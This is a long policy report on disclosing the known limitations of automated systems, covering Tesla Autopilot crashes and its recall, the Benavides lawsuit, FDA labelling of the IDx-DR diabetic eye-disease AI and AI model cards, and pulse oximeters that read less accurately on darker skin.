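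In the first experiment, everyone watched a video on how three functions work and where they fail, the third being a partial driving automation system modelled on Hyundai's. One group got only this video. A second group also learned about drivers' own tendencies, such as trusting the car too much. A third group had their quiz answers corrected and discussed before watching. Participants then drove through nine short simulator scenarios and were told to switch a function off whenever they thought it had reached its limits.

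Feedback produced the largest gain in knowledge. On adaptive cruise control, scores rose from 62% to 91% in the group that received corrected answers, and from 70% to 82% in the group that only watched the video. The comparison overstates the benefit of feedback, because the second quiz repeated the questions whose answers the researchers had just explained.

The extra knowledge did not lead to better decisions. All three groups made the right choice about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Results varied much more by scenario:

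| Scenario | Drivers who chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Heavy traffic ahead, using cruise control | 98% |
| Lower speed limit, using cruise control | 92% |
| Faded lane markings, using lane keeping | 48% |
| Dark tunnel, using cruise control | 43% |

Ordinary driving sense was enough in the two easy scenarios. Braking switched cruise control off, so a driver who braked for slow traffic counted as correct. In the tunnel and on the road with faded markings, nothing was obviously wrong. Drivers had to remember that the function was unreliable in those conditions and recognise that they were in them, and about half did not. Those who switched a function off usually did so after the limitation had begun, on average about ten seconds after.

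The second experiment compared video lessons with lessons in a real car, and watching with practising. In-car lessons taught people more, but no type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching off.

The Penn State results undermine the assumption that a higher quiz score means safer driving, but they do not show that training is useless on the road. Every participant received some training, so the experiments could only compare one kind with another. The simulated functions also kept working when they were supposed to be unreliable, so drivers who left them on never saw them fail. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one that Zhang, Kim and Brennan review, simulator practice with a collision warning led to safer behaviour than reading a manual. In another, information drawn from manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

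### The 467 Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began EA22002, its Engineering Analysis of Autopilot, in June 2022. Investigators examined 956 reported crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three categories.

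In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally cancelled Autosteer by moving the steering wheel. In 145, the car left the road where the tyres had little grip, such as on wet surfaces.

The slippery-road crashes bear most directly on disclosure, because NHTSA notes that using Autopilot in such conditions went against Tesla's recommendations. Tesla had identified the failure class and advised drivers about it, but drivers could still switch the system on. We can't tell from the number of crashes how many drivers followed the advice, since those who did would not be counted, but we can tell that a serious problem remained. Drivers may not have known about the advice, or may have thought the road was not slippery enough to matter, since grip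 is hard to judge before the tyres lose it.

NHTSA mainly blamed a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and took a large share of control, which encouraged drivers' confidence in it, but its checks on their attention were weak. The agency concluded that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

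### A recall that strengthened warnings

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, covering about two million cars. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla stated in its filing that it disagreed with the agency's findings. The company nevertheless acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent out a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

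- An optional setting lets drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this setting on, moving the steering wheel cancels cruise control along with Autosteer, and the car slows noticeably, so the driver can tell that the system has stopped steering.
- The car checks attention more strictly as it approaches traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot starts.
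- Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts are larger and higher on the screen.

By January 2026, the Autopilot recall update was installed on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). No manual reaches nearly as large a share of drivers. But most of the update dealt with inattention in general, and none of its five parts told drivers more about where Autopilot fails.

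Drivers can also learn to respond to attention reminders without staying attentive. In a 2024 IIHS study, people new to Autopilot drove a Tesla with it for a month. They soon learned the timing of the reminders and responded quickly enough to stop them from escalating, but then often went back to what they had been doing. The reminders did change drivers' behavior, but part of that change was learning to prevent escalation, so a fall in ignored warnings after the recall would not prove that drivers were watching the road more.

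### Whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the update had fixed the problem. The query's opening summary, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes in updated cars. These fell into the same three categories as the earlier crashes, in almost the same proportions.

| Crash type | Before the query | In updated cars | Part of the recall aimed at it |
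|---|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) | Closer monitoring, larger alerts, suspension |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) | None |
| Left the road after cancelling Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) | Optional one-pull setting |

Twenty crashes are too few to show that the mix stayed the same, and the mix would not show whether crashes had become less frequent overall. To measure that, NHTSA needs to know how many miles people drove using Autopilot with and without the update. It asked Tesla for these figures in May 2024.

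The agency had other reasons for doubt. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in the timing of warnings between the updated and older software. The one-pull setting was off by default in existing cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the extra monitoring after releasing it. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy".

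Tesla addressed slippery roads outside the recall, in a separate update meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which a tyre rides up on a film of water and loses contact with the road. An update that changes how the car behaves in the wet could help even drivers who have never read Tesla's advice. NHTSA wants to know why Tesla left the update out of the recall, how many crashes the company expected it to prevent, and how many it prevented.

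NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion to RQ24009. In September 2026, a House Democrat urged the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida lawsuit raises the question of whether a carmaker that warns drivers has done enough. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

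In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Model S crash and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

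Tesla argues that the driver's negligence caused the crash. After the verdict, it said that McGee had been speeding with a foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The argument has force, because anyone who looks for a phone at 62 mph already knows the danger, and a better description of Autopilot's limits might not have changed McGee's behavior. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce object more broadly to any legal duty for car makers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, in a brief listed in the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

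The case against Tesla is that its own marketing weakened its warnings. Electrek considers the verdict important because jurors saw internal evidence and could compare how Tesla promoted Autopilot with what the system did. NHTSA's findings in EA22002 support a related argument that telling drivers to pay attention is a weak substitute for stronger checks if the maker can foresee inattention and can build those checks in. The safety standards described earlier likewise rank information for users last among safety measures. On this view, McGee's carelessness does not clear Tesla, because the checks were meant to catch that kind of carelessness.

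The jury's split suggests a middle position, in which a driver who ignores an obvious danger bears most of the responsibility and the maker bears some. That seems sensible for a system that needs constant supervision but makes supervision feel unnecessary. It would be less fair to a maker with strong attention checks and consistent advertising.

Tesla's appeal was pending in the summer of 2026 before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $128 million. If the court rules only on the amount, it may not decide how far a warning protects the maker. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems failed in committee in March 2026, but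 its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Which routes changed knowledge and which changed conduct

Training is the best-supported way to improve drivers' knowledge, and even a manual works if people study it. Interactive lessons in the car look most promising because drivers chose to take them and, in the Penn State experiment, learned more in a real car than from a video. No trial has yet offered voluntary lessons and then tested whether drivers take over when a system reaches its limits.

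There is less evidence on how drivers behave. Reminders got drivers to respond to the car, though not necessarily to keep watching the road. Suspending Autopilot and changing how the car handles wet roads could do more, because neither relies on a driver remembering a limitation at the right moment. Comparing Tesla's mileage and crash figures from before and after each update would show whether these changes did more.

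## Labels on AI medical devices: the case of an eye-disease test

In the US, a medical device's label defines the patients and settings for which the manufacturer may market it, and a manufacturer seeking authorisation must submit the proposed label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These rules are stricter than those for car makers, who can warn drivers about fog and still sell a system for use in fog. An AI test for diabetic eye disease illustrates how much a medical device's label can do and how much still depends on clinic staff. The FDA authorised the test as IDx-DR in 2018, and it is now sold as LumineticsCore.

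### How a label narrows the use of a device

The label starts with the intended use, which is the device's general purpose. The indications for use then specify the disease or condition, the patients and the setting. Three grades of caution follow. A contraindication identifies patients the device should not be used on, a warning describes a serious hazard, and a precaution calls for particular care.

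Unlike anything in a car manual, the indications limit how the manufacturer can market the device. If they cover only adults, the manufacturer cannot market it for children until it gives the FDA evidence to support that use. Doctors may still use a device outside its indications on their own judgement, so the limit is stricter for the manufacturer than for the clinic.

FDA can also decide what the labels for a whole type of device must contain. IDx-DR was the first of its type, so FDA wrote a new rule for "retinal diagnostic software" when authorising it. According to FDA's decision summary, as reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the label for every device of this type must explain how to take good photographs and warn about what spoils them. It must also warn against using the device to look for other diseases. The manufacturer must summarise its clinical trial, describe the patients and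 give accuracy figures with confidence intervals.

### Who may take the test

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and this damage (retinopathy) can cause blindness if untreated. To check for it, staff in a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. An AI on the company's server then returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. A patient with the first result should see an eye specialist, and one with the second should come back in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, so the clinic may have nobody who would notice a wrong result.

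The manufacturer's current label, in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, limits the test to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics must use one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The contraindications rule out people who:

- are pregnant
- have blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct
- have a diagnosis of macular edema (swelling in the centre of the retina), advanced retinopathy, radiation damage or a blocked retinal vein
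- have had retinal surgery, laser treatment of the retina or injections into either eye
- are unusually sensitive to light, for example because of a medicine or a recent light-based treatment.

Only some of these exclusions concern errors by the AI. The last one protects patients from the camera's light. Pregnant women are excluded because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy, according to FDA's 2018 announcement, reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development. Waiting 12 months could be dangerous for them even if the AI graded their photographs correctly. People with visual symptoms need a specialist straight away, whatever the AI finds.

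The trial behind the authorisation enrolled only people without symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so it could not measure accuracy in people who had either. A contraindication can therefore cover a group that was not tested instead of a known failure class. This is an advantage of the device system, because FDA can keep a group out of the indications without proof that the software fails on it. A developer that discloses only known failures says nothing about groups it never tested.

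### The trial of 900 patients

IDx, which developed the IDx-DR test, enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. For comparison, certified photographers took wider and more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the IDx-DR results.

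The researchers could compare both results for 819 patients. Of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR caught 173 and missed 25, for a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others, for a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures beat their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target. The software caught every patient at level 43 or higher on the retinopathy grading scale, where more than mild disease starts at level 35.

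The summary also gives the positive predictive value, the share of patients with a positive result who had the disease, which was 73% in the trial. A clinic should be careful with this figure because it depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's patients had it, and for part of the trial IDx had deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar. In a clinic where only 10% of patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 48%.

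The researchers found no significant differences in sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity or site, but for some groups this is weak evidence that the test works equally well. Only 1.6% of participants were Asian, or about 14 people, and perhaps three or four of them had the disease. That is too few to detect even a large drop in sensitivity. The label rule requires a description of the patients, so a clinic with many Asian patients can at least see that the evidence is thin.

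### Photographs the software cannot grade

IDx-DR checks the quality of each set of photographs before looking for disease. If the quality is too low, the software gives the operator feedback and the operator tries again, using eye drops to widen the patient's pupils if necessary. In the trial, 65% of patients needed only one attempt, 24% needed the drops, and about 4% never got a result.

An image-quality check can make a device look more accurate than it is. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect skin disease. One rejects more photographs as low quality. If many of the rejected photographs are good pictures of difficult cases, that app will score higher only because it skipped them. FDA recommends reporting how many cases the check discards, and recalculating accuracy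 as if the model had got all of them wrong.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reproduces FDA's summary of a 2022 update to the eye-disease test, which included a new quality check. The manufacturer ran the new version on photographs of 850 patients from the original trial, 203 of whom had the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 173 | 171 |
| Missed | 25 | 24 |
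| No result | 5 | 8 |
| Sensitivity, leaving out patients with no result | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity, counting no result as a miss | 85.2% | 84.2% |

The new version caught two fewer patients, but its sensitivity rose because the calculation left out three more patients. These differences are too small to call either version better, but they show why a label should give both figures, as the company did here for the FDA.

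For a patient with the disease, getting no result is safer than getting a wrong one. Digital Diagnostics instructs clinics to retest or refer patients who get no result immediately, and warns that a patient who still has no result after eye drops may have a sight-threatening condition. A patient whose disease the software misses may wait a year for the next test. In the 2018 trial, ten of the 38 patients with insufficient image quality had the disease, about the same share as among the other patients, so the image-quality check did not seem to be excluding an unusually sick group.

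### Failures left to the clinic

The software analyses only the photographs. It receives no information about pregnancy, symptoms or earlier treatment, so it cannot turn away patients whom the label excludes.

| Known problem | Who has to catch it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or badly framed photographs | The software | The operator retakes them or the clinic refers the patient |
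| Pregnancy, symptoms or earlier eye treatment | Clinic staff | An eye specialist examines the patient instead |
| Photographs from another camera | Clinic staff, whom the label tells not to submit them | Staff use the approved camera |
| Glaucoma and other eye diseases | The doctor | The patient has a separate examination |
| Retinopathy missed in a good photograph | Nobody at the time | The next test or eye examination may find it |

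The exclusions meet most of the five conditions for a usable disclosure. A nurse can ask a patient about pregnancy or floaters before taking any photographs, and a specialist is a better option than the software for these patients. But the exclusions may not reach the nurse. IDx tested whether newly trained operators could take usable photographs, which the company and FDA treated as the critical task. FDA's summary mentions no test of whether staff asked about the contraindications. Clinics could solve this with a short checklist if someone reads the label and writes one.

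The final row of the table is harder to deal with. Digital Diagnostics states that the software "will miss retinopathy in some cases", but a clinic cannot know which ones. In its benefit-risk assessment, FDA reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may still find it. That depends on patients coming back, so the label instructs clinics to strongly encourage them to do so.

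The record on the fifth condition is mixed. Since the 2022 update, the software has displayed its version number to users, and an agreed protocol specifies which changes are large enough to need a new application to FDA. But the public summary of that update does not break down results by age, sex or race. That breakdown appears only in the 2018 document, which reports results for the older version.

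### What FDA's draft asks labels to disclose

FDA's January 2025 draft, which also discusses the two skin apps, makes recommendations for all AI devices. It lists 14 headings for a label. Under the one on limitations, FDA asks for "all known limitations" of the device or model, including those too minor for a contraindication, warning or precaution. FDA's example is a model whose training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. When the model suggests that diagnosis, the doctor would benefit from knowing how little data supports it. This example meets the condition on matching, because the doctor can tell from the suggested diagnosis that the warning applies.

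FDA recommends that labels report performance for subgroups defined by age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital site and equipment, all with confidence intervals. Pulse oximeters, which are less accurate on darker skin, show why subgroup results are needed (see the section below). If users can adjust the device's alarm threshold, the label should give subgroup results for each setting.

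For inputs, the label should list compatible equipment, explain how to prepare the data and describe what happens if some of it is missing. FDA also wants manufacturers to define terms that seem obvious. For example, a hospital may record a patient's own description of their sex while the model expects sex at birth, and the software would accept either without showing an error.

The draft advises manufacturers to put information on the screen when users need it, and to test whether people can both find and apply it. It also says that if a device carries a significant clinical risk, such as poor performance in one group of patients, disclosure "alone may not be an adequate risk control". This agrees with the order of safety measures described earlier.

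### The example model card, line by line

The FDA suggests, but does not require, that manufacturers include a model card. The example card it filled in is for an imaginary program that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall.

| Line on the card | FDA's example | What a clinic can do with it |
|---|---|---|
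| Name, version and date | Disease X Screening Model, 1.0.1, December 2023 | Check that the card matches the installed version |
| Architecture | Convolutional neural network | Very little |
| Intended user | Healthcare professionals | Keep patients from using it alone |
| Indications | Patients over 22, with ECGs from four compatible devices; not a diagnosis on its own | Select patients and order further tests |
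| Place in care | First screening, followed for example by a heart ultrasound | Decide where to use it |
| Clinical benefit | Screening where heart imaging may be unavailable | Decide whether it is needed |
| Input | Ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG, at 500 readings a second | Check the equipment's settings |
| Reference standard | Heart ultrasound within 30 days | Judge how far to trust the accuracy figures |
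| Validation study | 25,000 patients at five US health systems | Compare them with its own patients |
| Exclusions from the study | Under-22s, missing data, other ECG models, recordings of the wrong length, pacemakers | Avoid relying on the result in these cases |
| Results | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 83%, positive predictive value 55% and negative 95% | Expect nearly half of positive results to be false |
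| Non-clinical testing | Usability, security and software tests took place | Nothing, because the card gives no results |
| Potential risks | Wrong follow-up because of bias or unsupported patients or equipment; over-reliance | Little, because the card does not say where the bias lies |
| Information that could affect risk | Only 10% of participants were under 40 | Take extra care with younger patients |
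| Computing resources | Left blank | Nothing |
| Local testing | One month of data collection before full use | Find problems before they affect every patient |
| Monitoring | An accuracy check every six months, with an automatic email if results are out of range | Make sure someone acts on the email |
| Reports, changes and faults | Anonymised results from all sites; users should report faults within 48 hours | Compare sites and report problems |
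| Development data | 30,000 patients from two hospital networks | Look for groups that are missing |

The most useful lines on the completed example card concern patients, equipment and local testing. But the example leaves out the line for "known biases or failure modes" that appears in FDA's blank outline. This is a serious omission because a manufacturer that copied the example could produce a card without naming any failure class.

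The pacemaker exclusion is also easy to miss. The indications don't mention pacemakers, so a patient with one appears to qualify for the test. Only readers who reach the list of study exclusions will learn that the manufacturer has no evidence for such patients. A real card should list the lack of evidence as a limitation next to the indications.

The card warns about only one specific group, people under 40, which is an odd choice. They made up 10% of the study, or 2,500 people, while Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, whom the card does not mention, made up 0.3%, or about 75 people. If a fifth of those 75 had the disease, as in the whole study, the estimate of the test's sensitivity for them would rest on about 15 patients, and its confidence interval would run from roughly 60% to 95%. The card also omits people over 79, for whom positive results were less reliable than for any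 other age group. The subgroup figures are in the longer public summary that surrounds the card. They are invented, but manufacturers may well copy the way FDA has arranged them.

The same summary has a plain-language passage that would improve the card. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the program would catch 168 of those 200 and raise 136 false alarms. A busy doctor will probably find this easier to use than four percentages with their intervals.

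### Still a draft in 2026

The guidance was not final in April 2026, when FDA's head of medical devices, Michelle Tarver, said the agency was reviewing comments to issue a final version, as MedTech Dive reported. FDA had put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. B-list documents come out only "as resources permit", according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), in October AI was again among the agency's guidance priorities, this time for fiscal 2027, which suggests that the work was unfinished.

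Even a final version of the guidance would not bind manufacturers. FDA uses "should" in its guidance to mean a recommendation, so a company can take another approach that satisfies the underlying law. The labelling rule for retinal software, by contrast, is a binding regulation. A later section covers other binding disclosure rules, including those for health-record software.

### The case for fuller labels

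Fuller labels would help clinics most where they now have to guess, for example about patients who have pacemakers or who belong to groups barely represented in a trial. Clinics would also know more about whether a device suits their patients before they buy it.

Listing known limitations on a label costs a manufacturer little because it already has the information, but measuring accuracy separately for every subgroup is expensive. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, a company needs nearly 200 patients with the disease. If the disease is as common as in the IDx-DR trial, the company would have to recruit more than 800 people for each subgroup, almost as many as in the whole trial. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of patients in each subgroup with whatever results exist, so that readers can see where evidence is limited.

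According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the device industry trade association AdvaMed raised a different objection, arguing that FDA's draft does not fully acknowledge existing rules on risk management and quality systems. This is a fair concern if companies must document the same work twice, but it is a weaker argument against the label itself, because hospitals normally cannot read a manufacturer's internal quality records.

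Length is a more serious problem. The FDA's example card is about four pages long and still leaves out the subgroup results. The agency acknowledges that extra information can hinder understanding, and suggests digital labels with sections that readers can expand. Manufacturers could also start with the limitations that change what a clinic does and describe the network's architecture last.

Clinicians may not read even a good label, as the earlier evidence on car manuals suggests. But in a clinic, one person can read the label for everyone else and turn it into a checklist or training. FDA writes, without citing a study, that appropriate transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. Greater willingness doesn't mean people will use the device well, and it could increase over-reliance if they skip the label's limitations.

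Hospitals and doctors also have reason to resist taking on more of this work. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument supports fuller disclosure, since the makers hold the test results, but it also counts against using a longer label to pass responsibility to the clinic.

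Manufacturers could move some contraindications from the label into the software so that staff have less to remember. The software for a retinal test could display questions about whether the patient is pregnant, has symptoms or has had eye treatment, and block the test if any answer is yes. Staff could still click through the questions carelessly, but they would see them before every test.

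## Pulse oximeters that read less accurately on darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It tends to read higher on darker skin, so it is more likely to miss dangerously low oxygen there. The case is useful here, even though the device is not an AI system, because researchers have measured this failure class well and written about it for decades. The FDA has warned about it since 2021, but a nurse who reads the warning has no quick and reliable way to get a more accurate measurement.

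### How the device turns light into a reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs light differently depending on whether it is carrying oxygen. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much of each gets through. Each heartbeat pushes fresh blood into the finger, so part of each signal pulses while the rest, which includes the effect of skin and bone, stays steady. The device combines the signals into a ratio:

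R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A rough textbook formula estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, as 110 − 25R. If R is 0.8, the formula gives 90%. Manufacturers replace this formula with their own calibration, based on tests with volunteers.

Dividing by the steady signal should cancel out the effect of skin colour, but does not do so completely. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on live pigs that pigment makes the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen. If pigment lowered R from 0.8 to 0.72, the device would show an oxygen saturation of 92% instead of 90%.

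One suspected cause is that the device's red light contains a range of wavelengths. Skin pigment absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths, and the longer ones that remain are less useful for distinguishing blood with oxygen from blood without it. In a simulation described in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, the width of this range affected the size of the bias. Manufacturers may also have calibrated early devices on too few people with dark skin.

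### Thirty years of reports before a warning

*Undiagnosed and Undertreated* traces reports of inaccurate oximeters to the 1970s. In 1987, Cecil and colleagues found that oximeters were less accurate in patients with darker skin. In 1990, Jubran and Tobin found that, among patients on ventilators, readings were reliable for White patients but too high for Black patients.

These findings had little effect on testing. FDA's 2013 guidance recommended that each accuracy study include at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of participants if that was more. FDA later acknowledged that such studies were too small to detect differences between groups.

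In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study that drew wide attention, comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes of them. They looked for hidden low oxygen, meaning a true saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%.

| Setting | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
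| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The researchers used existing hospital records, so they could not rule out every other difference between the groups. They also used race as a stand-in for skin colour. But the gap was nearly threefold in both sets of hospitals.

The two measures from the first section show why this failure is hard to act on. In the Michigan data, Black patients accounted for 21% of the readings but 47% of the missed cases, so the class has a coverage of 47%. Its error ratio is only 0.13, compared with 4 for the woodpeckers. A birdwatcher who rejects every woodpecker answer will usually be right, but a nurse who assumed that every such reading in a Black patient had missed dangerously low oxygen would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

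### How a small bias leads to many missed cases

Most later studies find a bias in the same direction, but often a small one. In the review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, 30 of 44 studies reported more overestimation on darker skin. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study at one hospital, found only differences within the device's expected error.

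Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) showed in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* why a small average bias can still be dangerous. They studied 903 intensive care patients, using five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied to Covid patients at home. They measured skin tone with an instrument and compared about 11,000 oximeter readings with blood tests.

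Readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. But when true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases on dark skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. A patient at home with a reading above 94% would not have been told to seek help.

Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92% and the oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. If the errors average zero, the oximeter will show more than 94% about 16% of the time. If it reads 1.5 points too high on average, it will do so about 40% of the time.

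All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so the upward bias on darker skin sometimes made readings more accurate and caused fewer false alarms. EquiOx, a US study of 631 intensive care patients reported by Healio (2025), found a similar pattern. *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* (Abella, 2025) reports that the study's readings were too low on average for everyone, but less so on darker skin.

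### The 2021 notice and the 2025 draft

FDA published its safety notice, *Pulse Oximeter Accuracy and Limitations*, on 19 February 2021, after US senators asked it to review the devices, as MedTech Dive reported. The notice lists skin pigmentation among several factors that can affect a reading, along with poor circulation, cold skin and nail polish. It advises clinicians to treat readings as estimates, look up their device's accuracy and rely on trends in readings where possible.

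The notice cites the threefold gap that Sjoding and colleagues found, but its advice to clinicians omits that readings tend to be too high on darker skin. This is serious because a nurse who does not know the direction of the error cannot tell whether to be more suspicious of a reassuring reading or an alarming one.

FDA then funded two hospital studies and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it proposed much stricter tests in a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. Manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter of them in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error would have to differ between groups by less than 1.5 percentage points at oxygen saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 percentage points between 70% and 85%.

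A device that passed could carry a prominent statement that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would list such devices on its website. Labels for prescription devices would also give the average error for each skin-tone group, which would be far more specific than the 2021 notice. However, the draft's sample warning, "Differences in skin tones may affect the accuracy of oxygen level readings", still omits whether readings would be too high or too low.

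Martin and colleagues doubt that the proposed limits are strict enough, because in their study a bias close to 1.5 points produced large differences in missed cases. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that commenters on the draft wanted FDA to justify the larger sample and align its guidance with an international standard under revision. The current standard requires only ten participants and has no rule on skin tone, so some increase in sample size seems easy to justify.

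The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor reports that FDA had made finishing it a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Like FDA's draft on AI device labels, it would not bind manufacturers even when final.

### What a reading of 92% can mean

Manufacturers summarise an oximeter's accuracy by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. According to FDA's notice, the result is typically 2 to 3 percentage points for recently cleared devices, and about 95% of laboratory readings fall within twice that distance of the true value. The table applies this rule to a reading of 92%.

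| Accuracy figure | Where it comes from | Approximate range for a reading of 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Better end of FDA's typical range | 88% to 96% |
| 3 points | Worse end of FDA's typical range | 86% to 98% |
| 4.15 points | Five intensive care patients with dark skin | 84% to 100% |

The last figure comes from slides that Johns Hopkins Medicine presented to FDA's advisers. The same FDA-cleared device scored 1.97 points on seven patients with lighter skin. Twelve patients are too few for a precise comparison. The errors on dark skin were mostly overestimates, so the true value is more likely to be in the lower part of the range.

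Even the narrowest of these ranges includes patients who need different care. Patients with conditions such as emphysema can qualify for home oxygen if their saturation is below 88%, according to the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, warns that a Black patient with a reading of 92% may be sent home with dangerously low oxygen.

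The range does not show how likely that is, because the likelihood also depends on how many patients have low oxygen. The review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* gives estimates from a large study of hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 95%, the chance that the true saturation was below 88% was 7.6% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients. When it showed 88% to 91%, the chance was 36% for Black patients. A reading of 92% is at the bottom of the 92% to 95% band, so the risk at that reading is probably above the band's average.

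### What a nurse can do about it

An arterial blood test is much more reliable, but it requires a needle in an artery and a laboratory machine. Intensive care patients often already have a tube in an artery for taking samples, but patients at home do not. The test also measures oxygen only at the moment the blood is drawn. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study in US veterans' hospitals, found that a recent match between the blood test and the oximeter was weaker evidence in Black patients than in White patients that later oximeter readings would be accurate.

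Nurses cannot reliably correct readings on darker skin by subtracting a fixed amount, because individual errors vary too much. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, readings were too high by an average of 4.3 percentage points in Black children and 3.5 in White children. Subtracting the 0.8-point difference from Black children's readings would remove the average gap, but the errors within each group had a standard deviation of 5 points. Martin and colleagues concluded that their results did not support one piece of clinical guidance for every case, because the error depends on the device, skin tone and true saturation.

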